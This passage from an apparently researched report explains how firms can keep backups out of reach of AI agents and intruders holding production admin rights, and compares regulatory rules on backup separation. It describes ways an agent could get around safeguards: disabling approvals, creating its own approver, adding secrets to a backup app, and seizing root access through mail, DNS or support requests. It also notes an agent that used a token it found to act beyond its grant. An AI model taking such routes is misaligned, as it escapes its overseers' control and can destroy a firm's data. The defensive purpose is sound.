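In July 2026, Microsoft was also testing a single policy that covers every mailbox, OneDrive account or SharePoint site, including new ones. This should protect accounts that an administrator forgets to add. However, Topedia's *Full Workload Backup in Microsoft 365 Backup (Preview)* (2026) reports that the policy skips anything already in a custom policy, even a paused one. If an agent paused a custom policy for the finance team's mailboxes, the general policy would not cover them.

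Microsoft argues for keeping the copies in its own service because restores are faster. It says that recovering large amounts of data from a remote, air-gapped store can take weeks or months, while its own large restores can run at up to 2 terabytes an hour. At that rate, restoring 10 terabytes would take about five hours.

This is a good backup against an agent's mistake. The agent can request a deletion, but staff have far longer to reverse it than the 48 hours Railway allows. It is poor protection against the loss of the tenant itself, because the backups are lost along with the live data. Microsoft deletes all customer data within 180 days of a Microsoft 365 subscription ending.

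A company can also buy this storage through another vendor without realizing it. Veeam's Express backups, for example, use Veeam's console but keep the data in Microsoft's backup storage. Veeam's *Offboarding Protection Units* describes the same 90-day wait, with permanent deletion on day 91.

### Google's exports

Google's nearest equivalent is a data export. Every Workspace edition includes a basic version, which copies the organization's data to temporary storage at Google. Google emails all super administrators when an export starts and withholds the result for at least 48 hours. It deletes the copy 60 days after the export began, so the export works as a backup only if somebody downloads it and keeps it elsewhere.

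In June, Google (2026) added scheduled exports of Gmail, Drive and Chat to a storage bucket that the customer owns. A full export runs every three, six or twelve months, with smaller ones in between. One option copies the last five days' data every three days, so consecutive runs overlap by two days. If one run fails, the next still misses a day's data, because it copies only five of the six days since the last good run. Google says an automated job repairs such gaps, and a firm can check this in the export history.

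The Google account that writes exports to the bucket needs permission to create and read files but not to delete them, according to Google's *Export your Workspace data using local data storage*. This makes it close to the append-only credential that Borg and restic users set up by hand.

The administrators have much more power than that account. A super administrator can turn the exports off with a button, according to Google's *Set up an incremental data export*. The bucket's administrators can delete its contents unless a locked retention period protects them, and if the bucket is in production's own Google Cloud organization, those administrators include any super administrator. The setup requires only the bucket's name and some roles for Google's export account, so the firm could probably use a bucket in a separate organization with its own logins, though it should test this first.

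### Workspace approvals

Google added domain-wide delegation to Workspace's multi-party approval feature in 2024. When the feature is on, a super administrator who tries to revoke a backup service's delegated access needs a second super administrator's approval. Google also emails super administrators about each request, which expires if nobody responds within three days (Google, 2024).

This would stop an agent that was tidying up old applications, but it is much weaker against one that looks for a way around it. A super administrator can turn the whole feature off, after which new changes no longer need a second person's approval. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* does not include turning the feature off among the actions that need approval. The list also omits turning off scheduled exports and making someone a super administrator, so an agent might be able to create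 its own approver.

In this respect the feature is closer to a vault lock in governance mode than to Azure's Resource Guard.

### What outside services let a customer delete

An outside backup service should hold its copies where no production administrator can reach them, but most vendors let customers delete backups, and the details vary a lot by vendor.

Keepit's *Delete a connector* describes how a customer can erase an entire backup, including every snapshot, from the web console. The user types CONFIRM, and Keepit then waits 30 days by default before destroying the data. The real protection is the delay, because typing a word may stop a hurried person but would hardly slow an agent.

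Afi requires someone to approve a data deletion request, then allows a grace period in which the customer can still cancel. Afi's *Data deletion requests* says that unapproved requests expire after 30 days. Before buying, a firm should find out whether the person who makes a request can also approve it. Afi also advertises that customers can disable or limit console access for Workspace super administrators. This setting matters most, and the firm can check it by trying to sign in as a super administrator.

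Commvault's backup software has a compliance lock that stops users from deleting SharePoint backups or shortening their retention. Commvault's *Deleting Backed-Up Data for SharePoint Online* tells users who want to delete data to disable the lock first, so the lock is less final than AWS's compliance mode, despite the similar name. An auditor should therefore ask who can disable it and whether that person signs in through the production identity system.

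Customers have to take other claims on trust. Rubrik describes its Gmail and Drive backups as immutable and air-gapped, as THE Journal's *Rubrik Announces Google Workspace Data Protection* (2026) reported in March. Afi promises never to delete or change backup data without an authorized request, whatever happens to the customer's systems. Both claims may well be true, but customers can test only what the console shows. They cannot see how many of the vendor's employees could delete their backups, or whether the copies share an administrator with the vendor's other systems. An independent audit report would be better evidence than a product page.

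### The Commvault intrusion

An intruder can also use a vendor's access to production to move from the backup service to the customer. In 2025 this happened to customers of Metallic, Commvault's Azure-hosted backup service for Microsoft 365.

Microsoft first warned Commvault on 20 February about unauthorized activity by a group working for a government, according to Commvault's *Notice*. The group may have obtained some of the client secrets (the equivalent of passwords for applications) that Commvault's Metallic cloud application used to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. On 22 May, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in its *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) that the secrets had given the intruders unauthorized access to customers' tenants.

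The April version of Commvault's *Notice* (2025) said that "a small number" of customers were affected and that nobody had gained unauthorized access to the backup data the company stores. The only evidence for the second claim is Commvault's own investigation. Defense One (2025) attributed the intrusion to Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China, based on one anonymous source.

The intruders could get in without a customer's password or second factor because each customer's administrator had already approved the application, and Entra ID accepted the application's secret. Anyone with such a secret could do whatever the administrator had allowed the application to do, which for some backup products includes deleting files. If the same intruder could also delete the vendor's copies, the customer could lose both the files and their backups. A backup server that pulls from every machine as root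 carries the same risk.

CISA's advice helps only some of those customers:

- Customers whose application exists only in their own tenant can restrict its sign-ins to Commvault's network addresses. This needs an extra Entra licence, Workload ID Premium. It would block a stolen secret used from elsewhere, but probably not an intruder working from Commvault's own servers.
- Customers who control their application's secret should replace it at least every 30 days. Only a limited number can do this, because Commvault holds the secret for the rest.
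- Every customer can review which applications have more permissions than they need, and watch Entra ID's logs for new credentials on Commvault's applications.

In Entra ID, a production agent that administers applications may be able to add its own secret to the backup service's application, then use the service's permissions to read or delete live data across the company. It still could not delete the backup vendor's copies, provided that the vendor's console doesn't accept the same credential.

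### A configuration for a small firm

The table shows what an agent could do with the top administrator role in the production tenant.

| Arrangement | Stop new backups? | Delete existing backups? | What gives staff time or keeps the agent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Backup | Yes | Yes | A grace period, usually 90 days |
| Google exports to a bucket in production's cloud organization | Yes | Yes, unless a locked retention period covers them | The lock, if the firm has set one |
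| Google exports to a bucket in a separate organization | Yes | No | The separate organization's logins |
| Outside service that accepts production sign-in for administrators | Yes | Yes, if its console allows deletion | The vendor's delay, such as Keepit's 30 days |
| Outside service with separate administrator logins | Yes | No | The vendor's logins |

Suppose the firm has 40 employees and 1,000 gigabytes of data in Microsoft 365. It could use Microsoft 365 Backup for fast recovery and an outside service, with its own storage, for protection against the production administrator. The second copy needs more care:

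1. Two people hold administrator logins that exist only at the vendor, each with its own second factor. They use them on machines where no agent runs.
2. Other staff restore files through production sign-in, with a role that cannot delete backups or change retention.
3. The vendor waits at least 30 days before completing any deletion, and sends notices to a mailbox outside the production tenant. Password resets for the two administrator logins go to outside mailboxes too.
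4. The firm pays a year in advance and sends renewal notices to the same outside mailbox.
5. The application has the narrowest permissions that the vendor supports. The firm restricts its network addresses where possible and sets an alert for new credentials.

Only someone with one of the two vendor logins can then request deletion of the second copy through the vendor's console, and the 30-day delay gives the other administrator time to cancel the request. An agent in production can still revoke the service's access, so the firm also needs an alert when a daily backup fails to arrive. An intruder at the vendor is harder to stop, but Microsoft's copy may survive if the vendor's application has no permission to manage Microsoft 365 Backup.

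Microsoft charges $0.15 per gigabyte a month, which comes to $150 a month, or $1,800 a year, for 1,000 gigabytes. The outside service usually adds a per-user charge, and the Entra licence for network restrictions is extra. The firm also has to remove leavers from the vendor's console by hand and practise a restore with the separate logins.

A firm on Google Workspace must pay for storage and for an Assured Controls licence for every user whose data it wants to export on a schedule. If that is too expensive, someone can run the basic export every three months and keep the download with another provider. This takes little more than a few hours' work, but the firm could lose up to three months of mail, and someone would have to load the files back by hand.

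## Root and emergency credentials in AWS and Entra ID

The two logins that exist only at the outside vendor are the most privileged ones the firm has there. A separate AWS account or Entra tenant also has a most privileged login, which the firm needs to replace an administrator who leaves or to get back in when ordinary sign-in fails. But if that login's password, second factor or recovery mailbox is in production, an agent there may be able to take over the whole backup account.

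In May 2026, AWS published a design for recovering from destructive attacks. It requires that recovery not depend on production's identities. Suppose the small firm follows this design and keeps database copies in a standalone AWS account, outside production's organization. That account has no management account above it, so its root user is its most privileged login.

### What only the root user can do

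Ordinary administrators in a standalone account can do almost everything, including deleting unlocked backups. AWS reserves a few tasks for the root user, such as closing the account, changing the root email address, and restoring permissions after the only administrator has removed their own. If nobody can manage an encryption key, AWS Support can help recover it after confirming the request with a call to the root user's registered phone number.

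Some of these powers could rescue the firm in an emergency, but an agent signed in as root could also change the account's email address, which would lock the owners out, and then close the account.

According to AWS's *Reset a lost or forgotten root user password*, anyone who can read mail sent to the root user's address can set a new root password. The second factor still blocks the sign-in, but AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM* describes how to sign in when that factor is lost. The user enters the password, confirms a second email, answers a call to the account's primary contact number and types in six digits shown on the screen. Someone who controls both the mailbox and the phone can therefore sign in as root. An ordinary administrator in the account can change that phone number, so an agent with administrator rights there might need only the mailbox.

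### What a compliance lock withholds from root

Once a compliance lock is final, it restricts the root user too, but root can still schedule the deletion of a customer-managed key or close a standalone account.

The lock also has a gap that affects the confidentiality of backups more than their survival. According to AWS, it governs actions taken through AWS Backup, but not every action taken directly in EC2, AWS's virtual machine service. Someone working in EC2 cannot delete a disk snapshot that AWS Backup manages, but can share it with another account.

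If an intruder gains root access to the backup account or the management account above it, AWS expects backups in an air-gapped vault to survive. But the owner has to regain the accounts through AWS Support to reach those backups, unless an approval team can open the vault from outside the accounts. For a company that has to resume operations within days, a week without access may do almost as much harm as losing the data.

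### Removing root logins from member accounts

If the backup account belongs to an AWS organization, the firm can use central root management from the management account to delete the backup account's root password, access keys and second factor. After that, nobody can sign in as the account's root user or reset the root password by email. New accounts created in an organization have no root credentials by default.

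An administrator in the management account can open a short root session in a member account, which AWS limits by policy to one of a few tasks. One task re-enables password recovery, so that anyone who can read the root mailbox can set a new password. The management account can also change a member account's root email address, and AWS sends the confirmation code to the new address. An agent with administrator rights in the management account could therefore change the address to a mailbox it can read and restore the root login.

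The management account can also remove a policy that locks everyone out of an S3 bucket, so a firm that relies on a bucket policy to stop people deleting its database exports should assume that the management account can remove that policy too. S3 Object Lock in compliance mode protects the exports better.

Central root management clearly helps an organization with many accounts, because it leaves one root login to guard instead of dozens. But AWS lets the management account delegate central root management to a member account. If the firm delegates it to a production account, an agent there may be able to restore the backup account's root login. Central management also doesn't cover standalone accounts or the management account, which keep their root users.

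### Emergency accounts in Entra ID

Entra ID has no root user, but companies keep extra Global Administrator accounts for emergencies, often called break-glass accounts. Microsoft gives this advice:

- Create at least two, and make the Global Administrator role permanent so that nobody has to request it.
- Make them cloud-only accounts on the tenant's own onmicrosoft.com domain, so that they do not depend on the office directory or an outside identity provider.
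- Use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, either a passkey (a cryptographic login, which a hardware key can hold) or a certificate. It should differ from the method that administrators normally use.
- Exclude the accounts from Conditional Access policies, Entra's sign-in rules, if those policies block or restrict sign-in. A faulty rule could otherwise shut out the emergency accounts too.
- Keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, and use them only on a designated secure computer.
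- Send an alert whenever anyone signs in with one. Test the accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* still recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication. Practical 365 explains that this was once standard, but that Microsoft's mandatory multifactor rule now covers emergency accounts as well. A company that follows the older advice could find during an outage that the password in its safe no longer gets anyone into the admin portal.

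Excluding emergency accounts from sign-in rules makes their physical keys more important. A device rule delayed Storm-0501 in the second tenant, but such a rule would not apply to an excluded emergency account. An emergency account in the production tenant also doesn't protect the backups from production, because another Global Administrator there can reset its credentials. A separate backup tenant needs its own pair of emergency accounts.

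Microsoft's reasons for having emergency accounts include a lockout that an agent could easily cause. If every top administrator has to request the role, each request needs approval, and nobody has named an approver, the default approvers are the active administrators. There are none, so nobody can administer the tenant. An agent told to remove standing privileges could cause this lockout by following good security practice. If it also removed the emergency accounts' permanent roles, the company would have to ask Microsoft for help.

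### Routes to a login that nobody gave the agent

The most direct route is a shared password manager. AWS says root users can use passkeys synced through products such as 1Password and Bitwarden as a second factor. If the firm saves the password in the same place, an agent that can read the unlocked vault may have everything it needs to sign in as root. The firm should instead write the password on paper and use a hardware key that does not sync. Nobody should sign in as root on a machine where an agent runs, because AWS's browser sign-in for agents accepts root users.

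An agent that administers production's mail could request a root password reset and read the message, even if it first had to recreate a deleted root address. AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* tells customers to treat email servers, DNS and telephone providers as part of the security perimeter, and recommends a root address on the company's own domain, preferably a distribution list. That is sensible for most accounts but wrong for the backup account if production's administrators run the domain, because they could read the reset link in any mailbox on the list. The backup account's root address should be on a domain that production does not administer.

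An agent that manages a domain's DNS records can redirect the reset message to its own server without access to the mailbox, because other mail servers use those records to find where to deliver the domain's email. The firm should therefore register the separate domain and host its DNS where no production login works. The recovery address for the registrar account must not be in production or on the domain it protects.

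It is harder to judge how far an agent could get with a support request. AWS says that Support cannot modify account credentials "under any circumstances", but in its recovery instructions it tells customers who cannot use the registered email and phone to ask Support to deactivate the second factor. Support presumably asks for proof of identity first. An agent with access to the company's invoices, registration documents and scanned passports could make a persuasive request, so the company should keep the identity documents for this account offline. It should also decide in advance which two people may contact Support about the account, and treat any reply to a request those two did not make as a sign of an attack.

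The account's phone number may also depend on production systems. Many phones pass calls to a linked laptop, and the administrator of a cloud phone system can redirect a company number. AWS recommends a dedicated phone with an unlisted, unshared number. The firm should keep this phone off the company phone system, avoid linking it to a computer, and set an alert for changes to the account's contact number.

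AWS is offering a limited number of customers a new sign-up process that uses an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. If an employee creates the backup account with their work Google login, a Google Workspace administrator who resets that person's password may be able to enter the account. The process also creates a personal profile called an AWS Builder ID. AWS warns that if its owner loses access to the main mailbox and has no recovery address, even Support cannot reset the password. In August, AWS said that existing customers would keep their current sign-in methods, so this affects only accounts created the new way. The firm should create its backup account through the older sign-up process.

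### A custody scheme for the small firm

AWS suggests giving one group the root password and another the second factor, so that a member of each must be present. It also says nobody should have access to both the recovery mailbox and the phone. The small firm could apply these rules with two people who do not administer production, such as the operations director and the finance manager.

1. The firm registers a new domain outside AWS, pays for several years in advance, and creates one mailbox there with a mail provider that production does not use. It uses the address only for the root login and does not forward its mail. AWS lets customers list alternate contacts, so other staff can still receive billing and security notices.
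2. The operations director holds a hardware key that opens the mailbox and the registrar account. The director also keeps the root password, which is long and random, in a sealed envelope in a safe.
3. The finance manager holds a different hardware key, which the firm has registered as the root user's second factor, and the dedicated phone.
4. They sign in together on a laptop that they use for nothing else, and only after speaking to each other. An alert goes to both of them and to someone outside production whenever anyone signs in as root.

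The operations director can reset the password but cannot get past the second factor. The finance manager has the second factor but does not have the password and cannot reset it. An agent with full control of production does not have the password, a way to reset it, or the second factor. The domain, mailbox, keys and phone would probably cost less than $500 in the first year.

Every quarter, the two holders open the envelope and sign in. They check the contact details and the list of registered keys, and confirm that the alert arrived. They also request a password reset, because signing in with the old password would not test whether the mailbox still works. They seal the new password in a new envelope. The reset request should appear in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, as PasswordRecoveryRequested. AWS advises owners to look for such entries if they receive a reset link they did not request.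 Finally, the holders call the dedicated phone and check when the domain expires.

### When a holder is away or leaves

This scheme fails if either person is unavailable. If the finance manager is on a long flight when the firm needs the account, the operations director has the password and the mailbox but no second factor, and nobody can answer the phone. If the operations director is away, the finance manager cannot open the safe or the mailbox.

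AWS allows up to eight second-factor devices for a root user, so the firm can register a spare key and give it to a third person. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour. With two people, the chance of signing in is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A spare root key raises it to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. If a fourth person also has a spare mailbox key and a sealed copy of the password in a second safe, it rises to 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. A flood or a company trip could make several holders unreachable at once, so the spares should be in another town if possible.

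Registering a spare root key may turn off AWS's recovery process for a lost device. According to AWS's SEC01-BP02 guidance, this happens automatically when more than one device is registered. AWS's other instructions recommend several devices without mentioning this, and tell customers who want to turn the process off to contact Support. Until AWS resolves the contradiction, the firm should assume that the phone may not restore its root access, but still guard the phone as though it could.

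If the finance manager leaves, the holder of the spare key signs in with the operations director, removes the finance manager's key and registers one for the successor, who also takes over the phone. If the operations director leaves, the remaining holders change the root password, remove the director's key from the mailbox and the registrar, and change the safe's combination. These changes can wait a day or two because a leaver cannot sign in alone. The firm should be more careful when someone moves from one role to the other. If the operations director takes over the finance manager's duties and keeps the old key, that person can sign in as root alone.

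### Getting locked out

Customers have locked themselves out of AWS without any attack. One of them, ITNavigate, tried to sign in and found that AWS required a new root password. AWS sent the reset email to a mail server that ran on a virtual machine in the same account. That machine was off, and ITNavigate could not start it without signing in. Support's first two replies were identical and told the customer to reset the password.

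ITNavigate set up a temporary mail server and changed the domain's DNS records to deliver mail there, as Support eventually suggested. The customer then received the reset message and signed in. This worked because the customer could still change the DNS records while locked out of the account.

The customer in *Locked out of AWS root account* moved a company domain's DNS into AWS but forgot to copy the email records. AWS sent its sign-in codes to an address on that domain, so the customer could not receive the code needed to sign in and add the missing records. The account had no backup sign-in method. At the time of the post, the customer had sent AWS several recovery forms and was still waiting for a reply.

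Neither customer mentioned needing a backup at the time, but the same mistake would do far more harm in a disaster. If an agent deleted the small firm's production systems, including the root mailbox, the firm could have intact backups and no way to reach them. A separate domain prevents this and also keeps the agent out. Most of the other custody rules make lockout more likely, because each recovery route the firm closes to an agent is also closed to its staff.

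The more the root user could destroy, the stricter the firm should be about root access. Without a vault lock, someone with the root login could delete every backup in minutes, so it makes sense to have few holders and accept some risk of delay. With a final compliance lock and an AWS-owned key, the main danger is that someone closes the account, which the firm has up to 90 days to reverse. The firm can then keep more spare keys, and it should add holders on both sides before it lets any one person sign in alone.

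## Financial rules: DORA, Sheltered Harbor and Hong Kong's tertiary backup

Unlike a small firm, a bank has to satisfy regulators about how it protects its backups. They worry that a bank that lost its account records could not tell customers how much money they have. Most financial rules require a separate copy of the data or a separate system for restoring it. Neither helps much if an agent with broad rights in production can also sign in to that copy or system. Australia's regulator is the main exception, because it also asks who can delete both production and backups.

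### DORA: a separate system for restoring

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Copla's *DORA Backup Policy*. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, although a few kinds of small firm follow simplified rules.

Article 12, as reproduced by Advisera, requires firms to set up backup systems and periodically test their backup and recovery procedures. A firm that restores data using its own systems must use ones that are "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system" (ICT is information and communication technology) and protect them from "unauthorised access or ICT corruption".

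The segregation requirement applies to where the firm restores its data, which may not be where it stores its backups. This makes sense after an attack, because restoring data onto servers that an intruder still controls could ruin it again. But a bank could keep clean servers ready for recovery and still leave every backup in the production account, where one administrator could delete them all.

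The segregation sentence in DORA's Article 12 covers only restoring data, but vendors sometimes describe a stricter rule. Keepit's *Cyber storage and DORA* says that backup systems themselves must be segregated from production, which would be a better rule for isolating backup administration.

In February 2024, someone asked the EU's supervisors whether DORA's "source" system meant production or the system that stores the backups. The official answer, *DORA038* from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), confirms that DORA does not define the term. It explains that firms should restore on systems "not directly connected with the main one", which presumably means production. The answer does not mention administrators, accounts or sign-in. Two AWS accounts with no network link between them are arguably not directly connected, even if one management account can enter both.

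EIOPA interprets "own systems" as those for which the firm has full control and responsibility. This makes it unclear whether the term covers cloud servers, which a bank rents and shares responsibility for with the provider. It would be odd if a bank could avoid the segregation rule by restoring in AWS, so a cautious bank would assume the rule applies there too.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds detailed standards for managing ICT risk under DORA, including general rules on segregation of duties and privileged access. A supervisor could reasonably use these rules to object to one administrator controlling both production and backups, but that would be a judgement about the particular bank, since DORA's Article 12 does not settle the question.

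### Sheltered Harbor: a separate vault

The US Treasury runs regular exercises for the financial industry, and the Sheltered Harbor scheme grew out of one that imitated the attack on Sony Pictures. In that exercise, all critical systems failed, including the backups, according to an overview published by Norges Bank (2025), Norway's central bank. The exercises suggested that an attack on even one institution could damage public confidence in the rest.

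Banks, trade associations and other financial companies set up Sheltered Harbor in response. By December 2017 it covered about 400 million accounts, according to Fintech Nexus' *Banks Create The Sheltered Harbor Project to Prepare for Cyberattacks* (2017). Under the plan, if an attack disabled one bank, another could serve its customers from the stored data.

Each night, a participating institution copies its critical customer account data into an encrypted vault. Dell, which joined the scheme as a supplier, describes the vault as "completely separated from the institution's infrastructure, including all backups". An institution can run its own vault or use its service provider's, according to *Operational Risk*, a page from the US community bankers' association ICBA. The institution also needs a plan for giving customers access to their data and money in a worst case. Institutions that meet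 the standard can apply for certification, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*.

On a plain reading, "completely separated" rules out a shared identity provider, because the system that signs staff in is part of the institution's infrastructure. But the phrase comes from a supplier's summary, and only members can see the detailed specification. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether an assessor would fail a bank for using production's sign-in system.

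Sheltered Harbor allows a vault in the public cloud. In November 2024, Amazon's *AWS and Sheltered Harbor partner to help financial firms protect against ransomware* announced that the two organizations had defined a suitable architecture inside AWS. Elastio's *How to Build a Sheltered Harbor-Compliant Data Vault on AWS* describes the central requirement as a secure, immutable and isolated vault. A bank that already runs production on AWS could therefore keep its vault with the same provider. If it also put both under one management account, an administrator of that account could close the vault's account.

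Sheltered Harbor's board has approved closing the organization, which is now winding down, and transferring its main assets to its parent, FS-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about cyber threats. According to FS-ISAC's *Sheltered Harbor Announces Planned Wind-Down*, the specification will stay available to FS-ISAC's members, and a group of senior resilience executives will manage it. The announcement does not mention the future of certification. Banks can keep running their vaults, but a certificate from several years ago is weak evidence of who can delete the data today.

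### Hong Kong: a third copy, if the bank decides it needs one

Hong Kong borrowed the idea for its Secure Tertiary Data Backup, a further copy of a bank's critical data kept apart from both production and the ordinary backups. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, was concerned that malware could permanently destroy or corrupt data in both places. It cited Sheltered Harbor and asked the Hong Kong Association of Banks to write guidelines suited to local conditions, which the association issued on 30 April 2021.

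The HKMA's *Secure Tertiary Data Backup* (2021) told every authorized institution to "critically assess the need" for such a backup. There were 176 of these institutions at the end of 2025, according to the HKMA's *Banking Stability*, a chapter of its annual report: 149 licensed banks, 16 restricted licence banks and 11 deposit-taking companies. (The HKMA abbreviates authorized institutions to "AIs", which makes its circulars on artificial intelligence confusing to search.)

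The HKMA expected all retail banks, and foreign branches with significant local operations, to report by 30 November 2021 whether they would adopt a tertiary backup. A local bank's board had to endorse its report, while a foreign branch had to carry out the assessment under the scrutiny of its head office or regional headquarters. Each bank therefore had to consider the backup but could decide against it. The HKMA kept this approach in a later statutory guideline. *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024) "promotes" adoption but does not require it.

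Thales' *Complying to Secure Tertiary Data Backup (STDB) Guideline in Hong Kong* (2023) lists the guideline's eight principles, which include governance, a secure repository and restoration drills. It also lists nine characteristics of the vault, including "immutable", "air-gapped", "controlled" and "heterogeneous". "Heterogeneous" suggests that the vault uses different technology from production, which would help keep a single software flaw from affecting both but would not stop an administrator with logins to both.

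AWS also uses "air-gapped" for a vault separated from production only by permissions and account boundaries, so a bank and its supervisor could easily disagree about whether a vault that accepts production sign-ins qualifies. A cloud vault is probably acceptable in principle, because the HKMA's *Practice Guide on Cloud Adoption* (2026) supports responsible use of the cloud.

### New York: protection from "unauthorized" destruction

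New York's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, binds companies licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance Resource Center* lists banks, insurers, mortgage companies, money transmitters and virtual currency businesses among the companies covered. Its current wording dates from NYDFS's *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*. Companies must keep the backups they need to restore material operations, and these must be "adequately protected from unauthorized alterations or destruction". They must also store copies of essential information offsite and test at least once a year that they can restore critical data and systems.

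A company is exempt from these backup rules if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, or if its revenue or assets fall below set limits. The smallest firms, which are the most likely to have one administrator for everything, may therefore be exempt.

"Unauthorized" does not clearly cover an agent's mistake. An agent that misreads its task and deletes the backups uses a valid login and a permission the bank gave it. NYDFS could call the deletion unauthorized because nobody at the bank approved it, or could decide that the bank authorized it by granting the role. In either case, NYDFS could rely on the word "adequately" to object. DORA's reference to "unauthorised access" raises the same problem.

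Part 500 also requires multifactor authentication for "any individual" who uses a company's systems, with narrower duties for exempt small firms. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that uses a stored access key. The agent at PocketOS used a token it found in a file, so a second-factor prompt for staff would not have stopped it.

Each April, a covered company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign a statement either certifying that the company materially complied during the previous year or admitting that it did not. The company must keep the supporting records for five years, so before signing, the executives have a good reason to ask for a list of everyone who can delete the backups.

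### Australia: no single account or person

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds. In June 2024 it wrote to all of them about common weaknesses in their backups, starting with "insufficient segregation between production and backup environments". It also found too little testing of whether backups were safe from tampering and whether firms could recover quickly enough. APRA did not publish how many firms had each problem.

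APRA's *Security and adequacy of backups* (2024) advises firms to isolate backups so that a compromise of production does not spread to them. Access controls should stop "any single account or person" from having permission to modify or delete both production and backups. This is the clearest statement of administrative separation in these rules, and it covers a person with two logins as well as an account with too many rights.

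The advice is guidance, but it has some legal force behind it. If a firm finds a gap that could materially affect its risk profile or financial soundness, APRA treats the gap as a weakness the firm must report under CPS 234, APRA's binding security standard.

APRA's letter came a few weeks after Google Cloud accidentally deleted UniSuper's private cloud. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* presented it as a veiled response to the deletion, and Capital Brief's *APRA puts financial institutions on notice on data backup adequacy* also linked the two. APRA's advice would not have prevented Google's mistake. UniSuper had a copy with a second provider, but the letter does not ask firms to keep one.

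### The rules compared

| | DORA Article 12 | Sheltered Harbor | Hong Kong's tertiary backup | New York Part 500 | APRA's 2024 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Duty to assess the need; adoption recommended | Binding | Guidance; firms must report material gaps |
| Who is covered | Most EU financial firms | US financial institutions that joined | All authorized institutions | Firms licensed by NYDFS, except small ones | All firms that APRA regulates |
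| What must be separate | The system used for restoring | A copy in its own vault | A third copy, if the bank adopts one | An offsite copy | Control over production and backups |
| Identity separation | Not stated | Implied by "completely separated" | Not explicit in HKMA's circulars | Not stated for backups | **Yes**, for any single account or person |
| Approval for deletion | Not stated | Not in public descriptions | Not in HKMA's circulars | Not stated | Not stated |
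| Testing | Periodic | Recovery plan and, until now, certification | Restoration drills | Restore test at least once a year | Tests of both protection and recovery |
| One cloud provider for both sides | Not ruled out by Article 12 | Apparently allowed | Not settled by HKMA's circulars | Not ruled out by the backup rules | Not ruled out |

NIST's control CP-9(7) requires a second person to approve the deletion of backups, but none of the published texts does. Even under APRA's advice, a single backup administrator could delete every backup, provided that person could not also damage production.

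### Could a bank comply with one management account?

Suppose a bank keeps production and backups in two AWS accounts under one management account, and staff sign in to both through the same Entra ID tenant. The backups are in another region, in a vault without a lock. Once a year, the bank restores them into a third account that has no network link to production. An agent with administrator rights in the management account could delete both the production data and the backups.

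Under DORA, the bank has a good argument that it complies with Article 12, because the restored systems are separate from production and the bank tests them. A supervisor who wanted more would have to rely on the general access rules. In New York, the bank meets the offsite and testing requirements, and the rest depends on what NYDFS considers adequate. In Hong Kong, the bank could record a decision that it does not need a tertiary backup, but the HKMA would have good reason to object if the bank presented this vault as one.

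The bank would fail APRA's test because an administrator in the management account can change both production and backups. On a plain reading, it would probably fail Sheltered Harbor's test too, but no law requires it to join Sheltered Harbor.

If the bank removed the management account's ready-made role in the backup account, no single login would have permission to delete both production and its backups. That would satisfy APRA only on a narrow reading of "permission". An administrator could still create a new assignment through the shared sign-in service, and a Global Administrator could reset a backup administrator's password, so the bank would still fail APRA's broader aim that a compromise of production should not compromise backups. An auditor should use the broader aim and count any permission that an account could give itself.

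There is a reasonable case for leaving such details out of the rules. APRA describes its framework as "technology and vendor agnostic", and a rule about AWS management accounts would date quickly and be irrelevant to a bank with its own data centres. But APRA's sentence about accounts and people is specific enough to test without naming a product. EU and New York supervisors could ask the same question without changing their laws.

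### Evidence that the rules work

Hong Kong has the best public evidence of adoption. The HKMA reported in its *Banking Stability* chapter for 2023 that major banks had accepted its recommendation to keep a tertiary backup. It described how it was monitoring their progress in the following year's chapter, and in February 2026 it listed implementation among its supervisory achievements for 2025. None of these reports gives the number of banks with a working vault or the time a restore takes.

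Martin (2022) reports in *Thwarting Data Nightmares* that nobody had needed to use a Sheltered Harbor vault by the end of 2022. There appears to be no public report since then of a real recovery from either a Sheltered Harbor vault or a Hong Kong tertiary backup. This may mean only that no member has suffered a bad enough attack, but the vaults remain unproven outside exercises.

Better evidence may come from a framework the HKMA is developing to test how banks respond to and recover from an actual breach. The HKMA planned a first trial with selected institutions for late 2026. The test would be much more useful if it assumed the attacker already had the most powerful production login.

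### Supervisors and AI agents

Supervisors have begun to discuss AI agents with privileged access, but not in connection with backups. APRA (2026) made the most direct statement after examining a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It reported in April that their systems for managing identities and access "have not yet adjusted to nonhuman actors such as AI agents". It also found that many firms relied on written policy or later checks to control staff use of AI tools, where they needed technical restrictions.

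APRA now expects strong management of privileged access, controls over what agents do on their own, and human involvement in high-risk decisions. Its letter does not mention backups, but deleting a bank's backups would surely count as high-risk.

In its June 2026 circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats*, the HKMA warned that advanced models could make attacks faster and more frequent. It asked banks without a tertiary backup to reconsider whether to set one up, and banks with one to look for improvements. It also told banks to check that outside companies they depend on for recovery have enough resources to help. The HKMA encourages banks to use AI themselves, for example to monitor suspicious activity, and has given them guidance on generative AI in customer services. But the circular does not discuss a bank's own AI agents, which may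 already have the logins that an attacker would have to steal.

An Australian bank can cover this gap by applying APRA's two letters together. It would list every credential that each agent can reach, including those on the machines it runs on, and check that no agent can use them to delete both production and backups. An agent with two separate logins should fail that check, just as a person would.

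## Worked example: from an agent's credentials to backup deletion

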